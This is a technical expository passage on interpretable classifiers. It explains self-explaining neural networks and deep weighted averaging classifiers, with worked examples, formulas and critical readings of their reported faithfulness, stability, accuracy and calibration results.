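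The third step replaces the sum with a more general aggregation function $g$. For example, $g$ could multiply each term by a fixed positive number before adding. This broadens the definition but has had little practical effect, since Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a plain sum in all their experiments.

### The five conditions

In their definition, a self-explaining model multiplies each concept value by its relevance score, combines the $k$ products with an aggregation function $g$, and meets five conditions:

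1. The function $g$ handles each product $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$ separately, so no product changes the effect of another.
2. The output never falls when one of the products rises.
3. The relevance scores change little between neighbouring inputs whose concept values are similar.
4. Each concept means something to a person.
5. There are few concepts.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values and their relevance scores. A plain sum meets conditions 1 and 2 automatically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave conditions 4 and 5 to the judgement of whoever applies the method, because the right concepts for X-rays differ from those for loan applications.

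Condition 3 has a precise form. For every input $x_0$ there must be a distance $\delta > 0$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \le L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

This condition is weaker than it looks, because $L$ can be any finite number. If the concepts are the raw features, a standard neural network satisfies it, since a small change in the input changes the output by at most some finite multiple of that change. An explanation is usefully stable only if $L$ is small, and the definition sets no threshold.

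The last step of an ordinary classifier also nearly meets the definition. It is a weighted sum with the same weights for every input, so it fully satisfies the first three conditions and fails only the last two. Whether a SENN deserves to be called self-explaining therefore depends mainly on conditions 4 and 5.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remark that nearest-neighbour classifiers also belong to the class, but they don't give the construction. Each training example can serve as a concept, with the value $1/K$ if it is among the $K$ nearest neighbours of the input and 0 otherwise. Its relevance score for the label "cat" is 1 if it is a cat and 0 if it isn't. The sum is then the share of cats among the neighbours. The relevance scores never change, so condition 3 holds. Condition 5 holds only if one counts just the $K$ nonzero concepts and ignores the thousands of others. A weighted average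 of training labels fits the same form, with each example's weight as its concept value. The three hybrids of 2018 thus have closely related decision rules and differ mostly in what the terms of the sum refer to.

### A worked example, and one that explains nothing

Suppose a SENN for handwritten digits has three concepts. For one image, their values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, and their relevance scores for the class "7" are 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5.

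| Concept | Value | Relevance for "7" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.85 |

The score for "7" is 1.85. Removing concept 1 leaves 0.05, so almost all the support for "7" comes from that concept. If concept 1 stands for a long diagonal stroke, a person can check the image for one. The other nine digits also have relevance scores, making 30 in all, but an explanation normally includes only those for the predicted class.

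The relevance scores can mislead when read without the concept values. Concept 2 has a much larger score than concept 3 in absolute value, but contributes less because it is hardly present in this image. Concept values can also be negative, and then a positive relevance score lowers the total. A group of graduate students including Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, who rebuilt the method from scratch, make this point in the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting the contributions next to the relevance scores. It also uses raw inputs instead of learned concepts, on the grounds that explanations of learned concepts are "often dubious".

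Suppose a different network gives *every* image the concept values 1, 1 and 1. For the image above, it computes relevance scores of 1.8, −0.15 and 0.2. The contributions are the same as before, so the total is again 1.85, and removing concept 1 again leaves 0.05. But this sum doesn't explain the answer. Concept 1 is fully present in every image, so its presence can't be a reason for calling this one a 7. The network that computes the relevance scores determines the whole answer, in steps that nobody can follow, and the sum only splits that answer into three parts. Such a model could be as accurate as any other neural network.

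One way to detect this failure is to measure how well one can recover the model's predictions from the concept values alone. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes such a measure, called completeness. Constant concepts would get the lowest possible score, because someone who sees only the values 1, 1 and 1 for every input can only guess the prediction.

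Strictly speaking, condition 3 rules out constant concepts. If the concept values never change, the relevance scores cannot change between neighbouring inputs either, and the model would give every input the same prediction. But a network whose concept values vary by a millionth from image to image could still satisfy the condition with a large enough $L$. In practice, the training procedure has to prevent this.

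### What the training loss penalises

The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has three terms for a SENN:

$$\mathcal{L}_y(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \rVert \;+\; \xi\, \mathcal{L}_h(x, \hat{x})$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ determine how much the other two terms matter.

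The term with $\lambda$ is the stability penalty. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ records how much the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The Jacobian $J_h(x)$ is a table of the same kind for the concepts, with one row per concept. If the relevance scores were constants, the gradient of $f$ would be exactly $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$. The penalty measures how far the real gradient is from this, and so how far the model is from behaving like a linear model in its concepts. By the product rule of calculus, the difference is

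$$\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x)$$

which is the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the relevance scores.

A model with one numerical input and one concept shows what the penalty does. We can write the function $f(x) = x^2$ as $\theta(x)h(x)$ in several ways. At $x = 3$, its value is 9 and its slope is 6.

| Concept $h(x)$ | Relevance $\theta(x)$ | Slope implied by the explanation | Penalty at $x=3$ |
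|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $x^2$ | 0 | 6 |
| $x$ | $x$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | 6 | 0 |

In the middle row, a reader who treats the relevance score of 3 as a coefficient would expect an increase of 0.1 in $x$ to add 0.3 to the output. It adds 0.61, because the relevance score rises along with $x$. The penalty is highest for the constant concept in the top row and zero in the bottom row, where the concept does all the computing. The stability penalty therefore pushes complicated calculations out of the relevance scores and into the concepts. This makes the relevance scores more reliable as coefficients, but it may make the concepts harder to understand.

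The term with $\xi$ concerns the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want them to preserve the relevant information in the input, to overlap little, and to have an immediate meaning for a person. To preserve information, they train the concept encoder as part of an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input $x$ as $\hat{x}$ from the concept values alone, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ grows with the difference between the two. To reduce overlap, they encourage sparsity, so that only a few concepts are active for any one input. The loss has no term that encourages concepts to be meaningful to a person.

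Rebuilding an image also requires different information from classifying it. To redraw a 7, the decoder needs the thickness and slant of the writing, neither of which matters much for recognising the digit. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another student re-examination, objects that the concepts may contain information irrelevant to the prediction.

Both penalties penalise the network with constant concepts, but the classification loss doesn't. The Jacobian of the concepts is zero, so the stability penalty equals the full size of the gradient, as in the top row of the table. The reconstruction is also bad, because the decoder receives 1, 1 and 1 for every image and so always draws the same picture.

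How strongly training discourages such a solution depends on the two weights. With $\lambda = 0$ the stability penalty has no effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give only one value for $\xi$, 0.00002, and in an appendix they describe $\xi$ as the strength of the sparsity. If the same weight applies to the reconstruction, as in their formula, a reconstruction error of 50 would add 0.001 to the loss. The classification loss rises by about as much when the probability of the correct digit falls from 1 to 0.999. A very small gain in classification would then outweigh a large loss in reconstruction quality. The stability penalty applies only at the training examples, so a network can reduce it by being flat around each example and changing steeply between them.

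### Explicitness: what a person sees

Learned concepts have no names, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what each one stands for by displaying the few training examples for which its value is highest. An explanation consists of a bar chart of relevance scores and, for each concept, a small grid of pictures. Like DkNN, a SENN shows training examples to its users, but it uses them to illustrate concepts rather than to make the prediction.

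The first of the three properties that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested was explicitness, meaning that a person can understand the explanation immediately. For MNIST they trained a network with only five concepts, which forced it to group digits by shared features. In one example, a 9, Concept 3 counted strongly in favour of the prediction. The pictures for that concept, many of them 7s, seemed to share a diagonal stroke. Concept 4, whose pictures were mostly curly 2s, counted against the prediction.

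They compared these charts with heat maps from several post-hoc methods, which colour each pixel of the image by its importance. The SENN's explanation is shorter but less detailed than the heat maps. On CIFAR-10, the concepts corresponded to dominant colours and simple patterns such as vertical stripes. The network mistook one deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This is a plausible account of the error, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not test it, for example by changing the colour of the background.

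They judged explicitness purely by inspection, without measuring it or asking anyone outside the project to interpret the explanations. Readers also have to be somewhat generous when interpreting them, since a grid of 7s could stand for a diagonal stroke, a horizontal bar, a sharp corner or simply the digit 7. Hussain and the other students report that they struggled to find any example whose explanation made sense, and that such examples were not typical.

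### Faithfulness: whether the relevance scores predict the effect of removal

For faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a numerical test. They removed each feature or concept in turn, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and compared the drops with the relevance scores. On the poster for the paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write the measure as a correlation:

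$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(\theta_i(x),\; f(x) - f_{-i}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{-i}(x)$ is the output without feature $i$. A value of 1 means the drops rise in a perfectly straight line with the relevance scores, and 0 means there is no such relation.

Removing a feature from an ordinary image classifier requires painting over pixels in black or an average colour, which creates a picture unlike anything in the training data. In a SENN, one can instead set a concept's relevance score to zero, which removes its contribution from the sum.

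Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SENN with LIME and SHAP on small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository, covering topics such as heart disease and diabetes. SHAP is a post-hoc method that uses an idea from game theory to estimate how much each feature adds to the output on average, over different combinations of the other features. On these datasets, SENN used the raw columns as its concepts. They also tested SENN with learned concepts on MNIST. They claim that SENN did better on their measures, but they present the faithfulness results only as charts.

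We learn little about a SENN from a high value on this test, because the result follows largely from the design. Removing concept $i$ lowers the sum by exactly $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, so the test mostly checks whether the relevance scores are roughly proportional to the contributions. In the worked example, using the total instead of a probability, the correlation between the relevance scores (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) and the drops (1.8, −0.15, 0.2) is about 0.91. For the network with constant concepts, the drops equal the relevance scores and the correlation is exactly 1, so the empty explanation scores higher than the meaningful one. The test can detect a post-hoc explanation that misrepresents what a model does, but not concepts that carry no information.

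Al-Shedivat and colleagues provide better evidence of what a built-in explanation can achieve. They added noise to the features that the explanations referred to and left the rest of the input intact. LIME still produced linear explanations that matched the network's predictions almost perfectly, although the features were mostly noise. Their own model had to predict with its explanations, and its error rate rose. A user of the built-in explanations would therefore have noticed that something was wrong. But their model could use only mixtures of a fixed set of coefficients. A SENN's relevance scores are not restricted in this way, so useless concepts may not reduce its accuracy.

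### Stability: whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Stability received the most attention, and the stability penalty exists to improve it. *Towards Robust Interpretability* and its companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), argue that an explanation of one prediction is of little use if it no longer applies to an almost identical input. For an input $x$, the measure looks for the neighbour $x'$ that changes the explanation most, relative to the distance between the two:

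$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert f_{\text{expl}}(x') - f_{\text{expl}}(x) \rVert}{\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert}$$

For a SENN, the explanation $f_{\text{expl}}$ is the list of relevance scores. Lower values mean greater stability.

The companion paper applied a similar measure to seven post-hoc methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels the output is most sensitive to. The methods generally did badly. For example, a large image classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 for the correct breed, and 0.7307 after almost invisible changes, but the two saliency maps looked very different. LIME was especially unstable on digits, probably because it divides an image into a few large patches and a tiny change can alter how it treats a whole patch.

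SENN did much better than all the other methods on this measure. The poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gives values for a handwritten 7:

| Method | Instability $\hat{L}$ |
|---|---|
| LIME | 6.23 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.66 |
| Saliency map | 1.45 |
| Gradient × input | 1.36 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 |
| SENN | 0.01 |

However, the comparison mixes different units. For a SENN with learned concepts, the measure divides by the change in the concepts, while for all the other methods it divides by the change in the pixels. The scale of the concepts is also arbitrary. Multiplying every concept value by ten and dividing every relevance score by ten leaves all the contributions, the predictions and the stability penalty unchanged, but it reduces $\hat{L}$ by a factor of 100, which is more than enough to produce the gap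 between 0.91 and 0.01. SENN may well be the most stable method in the table, but the numbers don't prove that it is or show by how much.

The tests on tabular data are fairer because the concepts are the raw columns and the units agree. SENN was again far more stable than LIME and SHAP, but part of the difference still comes from what each method reports. For the linear model $f(x) = 3x$, a SENN can give the relevance score 3 everywhere, so its instability is zero. SHAP reports the contribution of $x$, which is three times its distance from the average, so its instability is 3. However, the search for the worst neighbour probably put SENN at a disadvantage, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow the gradient to find it for SENN but were limited to 40 trials per input for LIME.

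The more convincing evidence comes from comparing SENNs with each other, because differences between explanation methods can't account for the results. As the penalty's weight $\lambda$ increased, explanations became more stable on data about breast cancer and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. One pair of COMPAS records differed only in whether the person was described as African American. A SENN trained with the penalty gave much more similar explanations for its predictions on the two records than one trained without it.

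It isn't obvious that explanations should always be stable. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether one can expect a stable explanation of an unstable model. If a classifier relies on different pixels for two nearly identical images, a faithful explanation has to differ between them, and smoothing it would hide a fault in the model. SENN avoids this conflict because its penalty changes the model. The relevance scores become more stable because the predictions themselves depend on the concepts more steadily.

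This applies only to the relevance scores. The loss doesn't require the concept values to stay the same when the input changes slightly. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploited this gap in attacks. The gap and the difficulty of naming concepts have led to several later repairs.

### Accuracy, and which network does the work

NeurIPS (2018) accepted the paper. All three reviewers wanted more information about accuracy, and one asked for tests on harder images than digits. An appendix to the published version gives figures for both.

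| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SENN without the stability penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | 99.11 |
| MNIST | SENN with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 98.7 |
| COMPAS | SENN | 82.02 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 78.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | SENN | 78.56 |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the strongest penalty raised errors from 89 to about 130. The network behind the example explanations was 99.03 percent accurate, so on this task a SENN loses very little accuracy. On some other data, a moderate penalty even improved accuracy, probably because it made the network less likely to fit accidental details of the training examples. Hussain and the other students obtained similar accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but their version lost considerably more accuracy as the penalty increased.

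The COMPAS result shows that coefficients that vary with the input can improve on a linear model even on simple tabular data. The labels in this dataset are risk scores from a company's secret algorithm, so the task was to imitate the algorithm, not to predict who would commit another crime. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed records whose label disagreed with a large majority of otherwise identical records. The comparison with logistic regression is still fair because both models had the same data. However, a margin of 3.5 points on a few hundred test cases is not very precise.

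CIFAR-10 is the hardest of these tasks, and SENN looks weakest on it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call its 78.56 percent accuracy comparable to other models of that size. But the best image networks had exceeded 90 percent years earlier, so the result doesn't show that a SENN can match a strong classifier on photographs.

The network that produced the relevance scores was larger than the concept encoder in every experiment that had an encoder. On MNIST the two differed only in the last layer, where the relevance network had to produce ten scores for each concept. On CIFAR-10 the concept encoder had two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 filters. The relevance network had five, with between 64 and 512 filters each, followed by three more layers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the relevance network larger so that the model would remain powerful even with concepts as simple as raw features.

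One reviewer objected that computing the coefficients with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the coefficients are valid only in a very small region around each input. The architecture supports the first objection. On CIFAR-10, a user can see that a blue background counted against "deer" but not why, because the explanation leaves out the eight layers of the larger network that produced that relevance score. The second objection is true by design, and it limits how a user can apply an explanation. In the credit example, the linear model used the same coefficient, 12 points per missed payment, for every customer. A SENN might give one customer a coefficient of 12 and another a coefficient of 3, and neither explanation would contain a general rule that a bank or regulator could check.

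## Deep weighted averaging classifiers, November 2018

The deep weighted averaging classifier keeps an ordinary network and replaces only the softmax at the end with an average of training labels. This is a smaller change than in DkNN, which adds a search through every layer to a finished network, or in a SENN, which needs a second network to compute its relevance scores. Card and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed the classifier as a modification that should work for any network, whether its inputs are tables, images or text.

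### From class scores to positions

An ordinary network ends by computing $h = W f(x) + b$ and applying softmax to it. A DWAC computes the same $h$ but treats it as a final embedding, a position in space, instead of a list of class scores. It measures how far this position is from the positions $h_1, \dots, h_t$ of the $t$ training examples and averages their labels, giving closer examples more weight:

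$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{I}(y_i = k)\, w(h, h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} w(h, h_j)}, \qquad w(h,h_i) = \exp\left(-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}(y_i = k)$ is 1 if example $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is the Nadaraya-Watson average, applied to embeddings instead of raw inputs. A training example's weight is 1 at a distance of 0 from the input, 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.018 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3.

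Statisticians who use this average on raw data have to choose the width of the kernel, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Card and colleagues fix the width and let the network adjust the scale of the embedding during training. Doubling every number in the embedding makes all the squared distances four times as large, which has the same effect as narrowing the kernel. $h$ can also have any number of entries, because it no longer has to hold one score per class.

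Suppose there are only four training examples, two with label A and two with label B, at these distances from a new input:

| Example | Label | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 0.135 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0.050 |

The A examples have a total weight of 1.51 and the B examples 0.19, so the probability of A is 1.51/1.70, or 0.89. Example 1 accounts for 53 percent of the total weight. If its label were B, the probability of A would be 0.36, and without the example it would be 0.77. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) later measured each example's influence by removing it in this way. These figures are exact as long as the network stays the same, but they don't account for how retraining it on the changed data would move the embeddings.

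### Training against the rest of the minibatch

Computing the exact average during training would mean embedding the whole training set again after every small adjustment to the network. Card and colleagues use the minibatch instead, the small random group of examples that a network processes between adjustments. The DWAC predicts the label of each example $j$ in a minibatch $\mathcal{B}$ from the other examples in it:

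$$\hat{P}(y_j = k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\; i \neq j,\; y_i = k} w(h_j, h_i)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\; i \neq j} w(h_j, h_i)}$$

The loss for the example is $-\log \hat{P}$ of its correct label. If the input in the table were a training example, its loss would be 0.12 with label A or 2.2 with label B. To reduce the loss, training moves the example closer to others of its class or further from examples of other classes.

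The sum has to exclude the example being classified. That example is at distance zero from itself, so it would add a weight of 1 to the correct label. The network could then get the loss close to zero by spreading all the examples far apart, without learning which of them are similar.

This loss allows a class to form several separate groups, as long as each example has enough neighbours of its own class. This is because examples more than about three units away have almost no weight.

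The loss requires at least one other example of the same class in the minibatch, because otherwise the correct label gets a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. With a minibatch of 128 and 20 equally common classes, the most in any of the experiments, about one example in 700 would lack another example of its class. With 1,000 classes, almost nine in ten would. Wang and Sabuncu avoid the problem by requiring the comparison set to include the example's class.

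Each pass through the training data took about 50 percent longer than with softmax, and training needed a similar number of passes. The comparisons within a minibatch take little compute relative to the lower layers. Most of the extra time goes into embedding the entire training set after each pass to check progress on validation data.

Prediction uses the whole training set, but the network only has to embed it once, after training, and the embeddings can then be stored. For Fashion-MNIST, with 54,000 training images and ten numbers per image, that means storing 540,000 numbers, or about 2 megabytes. Computing the distances for a new image takes about 540,000 multiplications, compared with about 12 million for the network itself. Longer embeddings require more computation. Wang and Sabuncu, who use a similar formula with 128 numbers per image, found that averaging over a full training set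 of fewer than 12,000 bird photographs raised the prediction time from 4.0 to 7.8 milliseconds.

### How a DWAC differs from DkNN

A DWAC is trained with the same rule it uses to predict, whereas DkNN applies a new rule to a network already trained with softmax. Softmax training only has to put each class on the right side of a set of boundaries, so two pictures of cats can be far apart if both are on the "cat" side. DWAC training directly rewards short distances within a class. This doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy, since DkNN also stays close to softmax, but it should improve the neighbours. Wang and Sabuncu compared the ten training images closest to a test image under each kind of training, and found that these neighbours shared the test image's label more often with weighted-average training. The disadvantage is that a DWAC can't explain a classifier that is already in use, because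 the network has to be retrained.

A DWAC uses only the last layer, whereas DkNN searches every layer, so a DWAC needs megabytes of storage instead of gigabytes. It also excludes votes from early layers, where neighbours may share only a colour or a shape. But it can't check whether neighbours in the earlier layers support the prediction, which DkNN was designed to do. For the panda that a network classes as a school bus, a DWAC would find only school buses and give them high weights.

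DkNN uses distance only to choose a fixed number of neighbours, while a DWAC uses it to weight every training example. Users of a DWAC therefore don't have to choose a number of neighbours, but the full explanation of a prediction includes every training example.

### Accuracy and calibration on nine datasets

Card and colleagues compared DWAC with softmax on three tabular datasets, two image datasets and four text datasets. Both models used the same kind of network, and each figure is an average over five runs. The table also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities and the share of predictions that were correct.

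| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, softmax (%) | Accuracy, DWAC (%) | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | income above $50,000 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Covertype | forest type, from map data | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lending Club | status of a loan | 95.6 | 95.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | item of clothing | 92.8 | 92.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
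| CIFAR-10 | animal or vehicle | 89.8 | 89.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Subjectivity | subjective sentence or not | 94.8 | 94.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Stack Overflow | topic of a programming question | 86.9 | 86.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 90.5 | 90.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Amazon | stars in a product review | 74.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The difference in accuracy is clear only on Covertype, where it is 1.4 points. On the other datasets it is between 0.1 and 0.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. However, DWAC is less accurate than softmax on all nine datasets, which would happen only once in 512 times if the two were equally accurate. DWAC probably does lose some accuracy, but on most data the loss is too small to matter in practice. Calibration is about even, with softmax better on five datasets, including all three tabular ones, and DWAC better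 on four.

Card and colleagues wanted to show that the change works with different kinds of network, not to achieve the highest accuracy, so they did not use the strongest networks of the time. They note that their softmax network for CIFAR-10 was somewhat less accurate than others had reported for the same design.

It is not surprising that the two models perform alike, because their formulas are closely related. The squared distance in each weight can be expanded as $\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2h \cdot h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert^2$. The factor $\exp(-\lVert h \rVert^2)$ then appears in every weight and cancels in the division, which leaves

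$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \exp\left(2h \cdot h_i - \lVert h_i \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(2h \cdot h_j - \lVert h_j \rVert^2\right)}$$

This is a softmax over one score per training example, with the results summed within each class. With a single training example per class, it would be an ordinary softmax layer. A DWAC therefore keeps much of softmax's behaviour, including its insensitivity to whether an input is far from all the training data.

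### Credibility from the total weight

If every squared distance in the earlier table of four training examples were larger by 10, every weight would be about 22,000 times smaller. The probability of A would still be 0.89, but the total weight of the A examples would fall from 1.51 to about 0.00007. This can happen if the network places the input away from the training examples, at right angles to all the directions in which they differ.

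Moving away in other directions can make the probability even more extreme. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with one A example at 0 and one B example at 2. An input at −1 gets a probability of 0.9997 for A, and the A example has a weight of 0.37. At −5, the probability of A is 1 to ten decimal places, even though the A example's weight is less than one ten-billionth. Card and colleagues observed that in practice a DWAC, like other deep models, tends to assign high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

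They therefore base credibility on the weights before the division. Their nonconformity score is the total weight of the examples with the proposed label, with a minus sign in front:

$$\eta(x,k) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{I}(y_i = k)\, w(h, h_i)$$

For label A, the score is −1.51 for the original input and −0.00007 for the distant one. The scores are hard to interpret alone because distances in an embedding have no natural unit, so conformal prediction ranks them against the scores of the calibration set. If few calibration examples have as little support for their true labels, the distant input gets a credibility close to zero.

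The score can give a typical member of a rare class low credibility, because a class with 100 training examples can never have a total weight above 100, while a class with 10,000 may have a total in the thousands. The usual conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, since it covers the error rate over all inputs and not within each class. Card and colleagues mention guarantees for individual classes as a possible extension.

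On ordinary Fashion-MNIST images, the new weight-based score performed slightly worse than the standard score, which uses the predicted probability. Both kept the error rate within the chosen limit, which ranged from 0 to 20 percent, but the weight-based score led to slightly more predictions with several labels and slightly more with none.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

The new score was meant to help with unfamiliar inputs. Card and colleagues tested it on three pairs of datasets by comparing a DWAC that used the total weight with a softmax network that used the predicted probability.

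The clearest result came from Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on a piece of land. Both models trained on six of the seven classes, with the last one held out: *Krummholz*, the stunted woodland found near the tree line. Both classified almost all of the Krummholz cases as spruce or fir, with a mean credibility of 0.9 for softmax and 0.2 for DWAC. Since ordinary examples average about 0.5, the softmax network rated the unknown forest as more typical than real spruce and fir. A likely reason is that Krummholz grows at even higher altitudes. If altitude is evidence for "spruce or fir" over the other classes, Krummholz has more of it, and softmax doesn't penalize an example for exceeding the values typical of the class.

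DWAC had a smaller advantage or none in the other two tests. When models trained on Fashion-MNIST classified handwritten digits, both gave most of the digits a low credibility, and the DWAC values were noticeably closer to zero. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs from the internet, the two distributions of credibility were quite similar. This last test is hard to interpret because CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, so some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures show familiar kinds of animals and vehicles.

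The comparison is fairer than the original one between DkNN's credibility and raw softmax values, because both numbers are p-values. But it changes the network and the score at the same time. The improvement probably comes from the score, since a DWAC's probabilities are also high on unfamiliar data. Confirming this would require testing a DWAC with the probability-based score, and a softmax network with a score based on distances in its embedding.

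As Card and colleagues acknowledge, the total weight can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the network places it far from the training examples. Networks often place such inputs close to them instead. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduces the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, and counters it with a training penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) argues that, for a related method that also puts a kernel on top of a neural network, the training objective directly encourages feature collapse. The loss of a DWAC encourages the network to bring the members of a class together, but has no term to prevent feature collapse or otherwise control where the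 network places inputs from outside the training data.

### What the explanation looks like

The complete explanation of a DWAC prediction is the list of all training examples with their labels and weights. It is exact because anyone can recompute the probability from it. For Fashion-MNIST the list has 54,000 entries, so Card and colleagues propose showing only the examples with the largest weights.

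They give two examples from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. The first, "Drupal 6 dynamic menu item", belongs to the topic Drupal, a program for managing websites. Its three closest training questions are all about Drupal, with weights of 0.994. The second, "save data from editable division", belongs to the topic Ajax, a technique for updating web pages. Its closest training questions are about Matlab, Apache and Excel, with weights of 0.214, 0.133 and 0.130. The low weights and the mixture of topics are both good reasons to distrust the prediction.

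A prediction can be correct even when the weights are low. In an example from Fashion-MNIST, the DWAC correctly recognised a pair of wide-legged trousers but gave the closest pictures low weights, even though they looked similar. Most trousers in the dataset have narrow legs, so the network had seen few like these.

Two examples from the Adult Income data show how much a list of neighbours can reveal about the features. One is a 31-year-old man with a high-school education who works in transport. His five closest training examples all have weights of 0.999 and low incomes, and most resemble him in age and education. The other is a 30-year-old woman who works as a cleaner or handler. The DWAC predicts that she earns more than $50,000. Her five closest examples, with weights from 0.883 down to 0.460, include a 55-year-old woman in craft and repair work and a 22-year-old man in sales. They differ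 from her in most respects, but all have the same unusual entry of 99,999 for capital gains. A reader can only guess that this entry led to the prediction, because the weights don't show which feature placed the records close together.

With a two-dimensional embedding, users can also see where an input lies on a map of the training data. Card and colleagues made such a map for Amazon reviews. The reviews ran gradually from one star to five, although the network had treated the ratings as five unrelated categories. This kind of explanation can reduce accuracy slightly, as it did on Fashion-MNIST.

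### How much a short list leaves out

A short list of the closest training examples is useful only if it leads to the same prediction as the full list. Card and colleagues tested this by predicting from the closest examples alone and counting how often the label matched the full model's.

| Dataset | Agreement with 1 example (%) | With 10 (%) | With 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 98 | 99 | 100 |
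| Lending Club | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| IMDB | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Adult Income | 85 | 93 | 96 |
| Amazon | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| Stack Overflow | 81 | 85 | 89 |
| Covertype | 76 | 77 | 83 |

For images, ten examples are almost always enough to reproduce the model's predicted label. On Covertype they fail in 23 percent of cases, where a user who saw only those ten would expect a different prediction. A hundred examples still fail in 17 percent, which is less surprising given that the training set has about 470,000. A few close examples of one class can be outweighed by many slightly more distant examples of another. For instance, ten examples with a weight of 0.95 add up to 9.5, but 300 with a weight of 0.5 add up to 150.

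The short list and the full model may also assign different probabilities to the same predicted label. If the ten closest examples all show cats, the short list gives "cat" a probability of 1, even if the full model gives it 0.7. Card and colleagues therefore recommend short lists only as an approximate explanation of the predicted label.

A stricter requirement than agreement is a list long enough to *prove* the label. Someone who reads the list from the top can be sure of label A once A's lead is larger than the combined weight of all the remaining examples, since those might all belong to one rival class. The lead can't exceed the weight read so far, so the reader has to get through at least half of the total weight. If the 5,400 trousers in the Fashion-MNIST training set formed one tight group with nearly equal weights, proving that a picture shows trousers would take about 2,700 of them.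 Card and colleagues report that most test inputs need a substantial share of the training examples before the label is certain.

By the same arithmetic, a training question with a displayed weight of 0.994 does not account for 99.4 percent of the decision. The Stack Overflow training set contains roughly 800 questions about Drupal, and if they all had similar weights, the three in the example would account for less than half a percent of the total weight.

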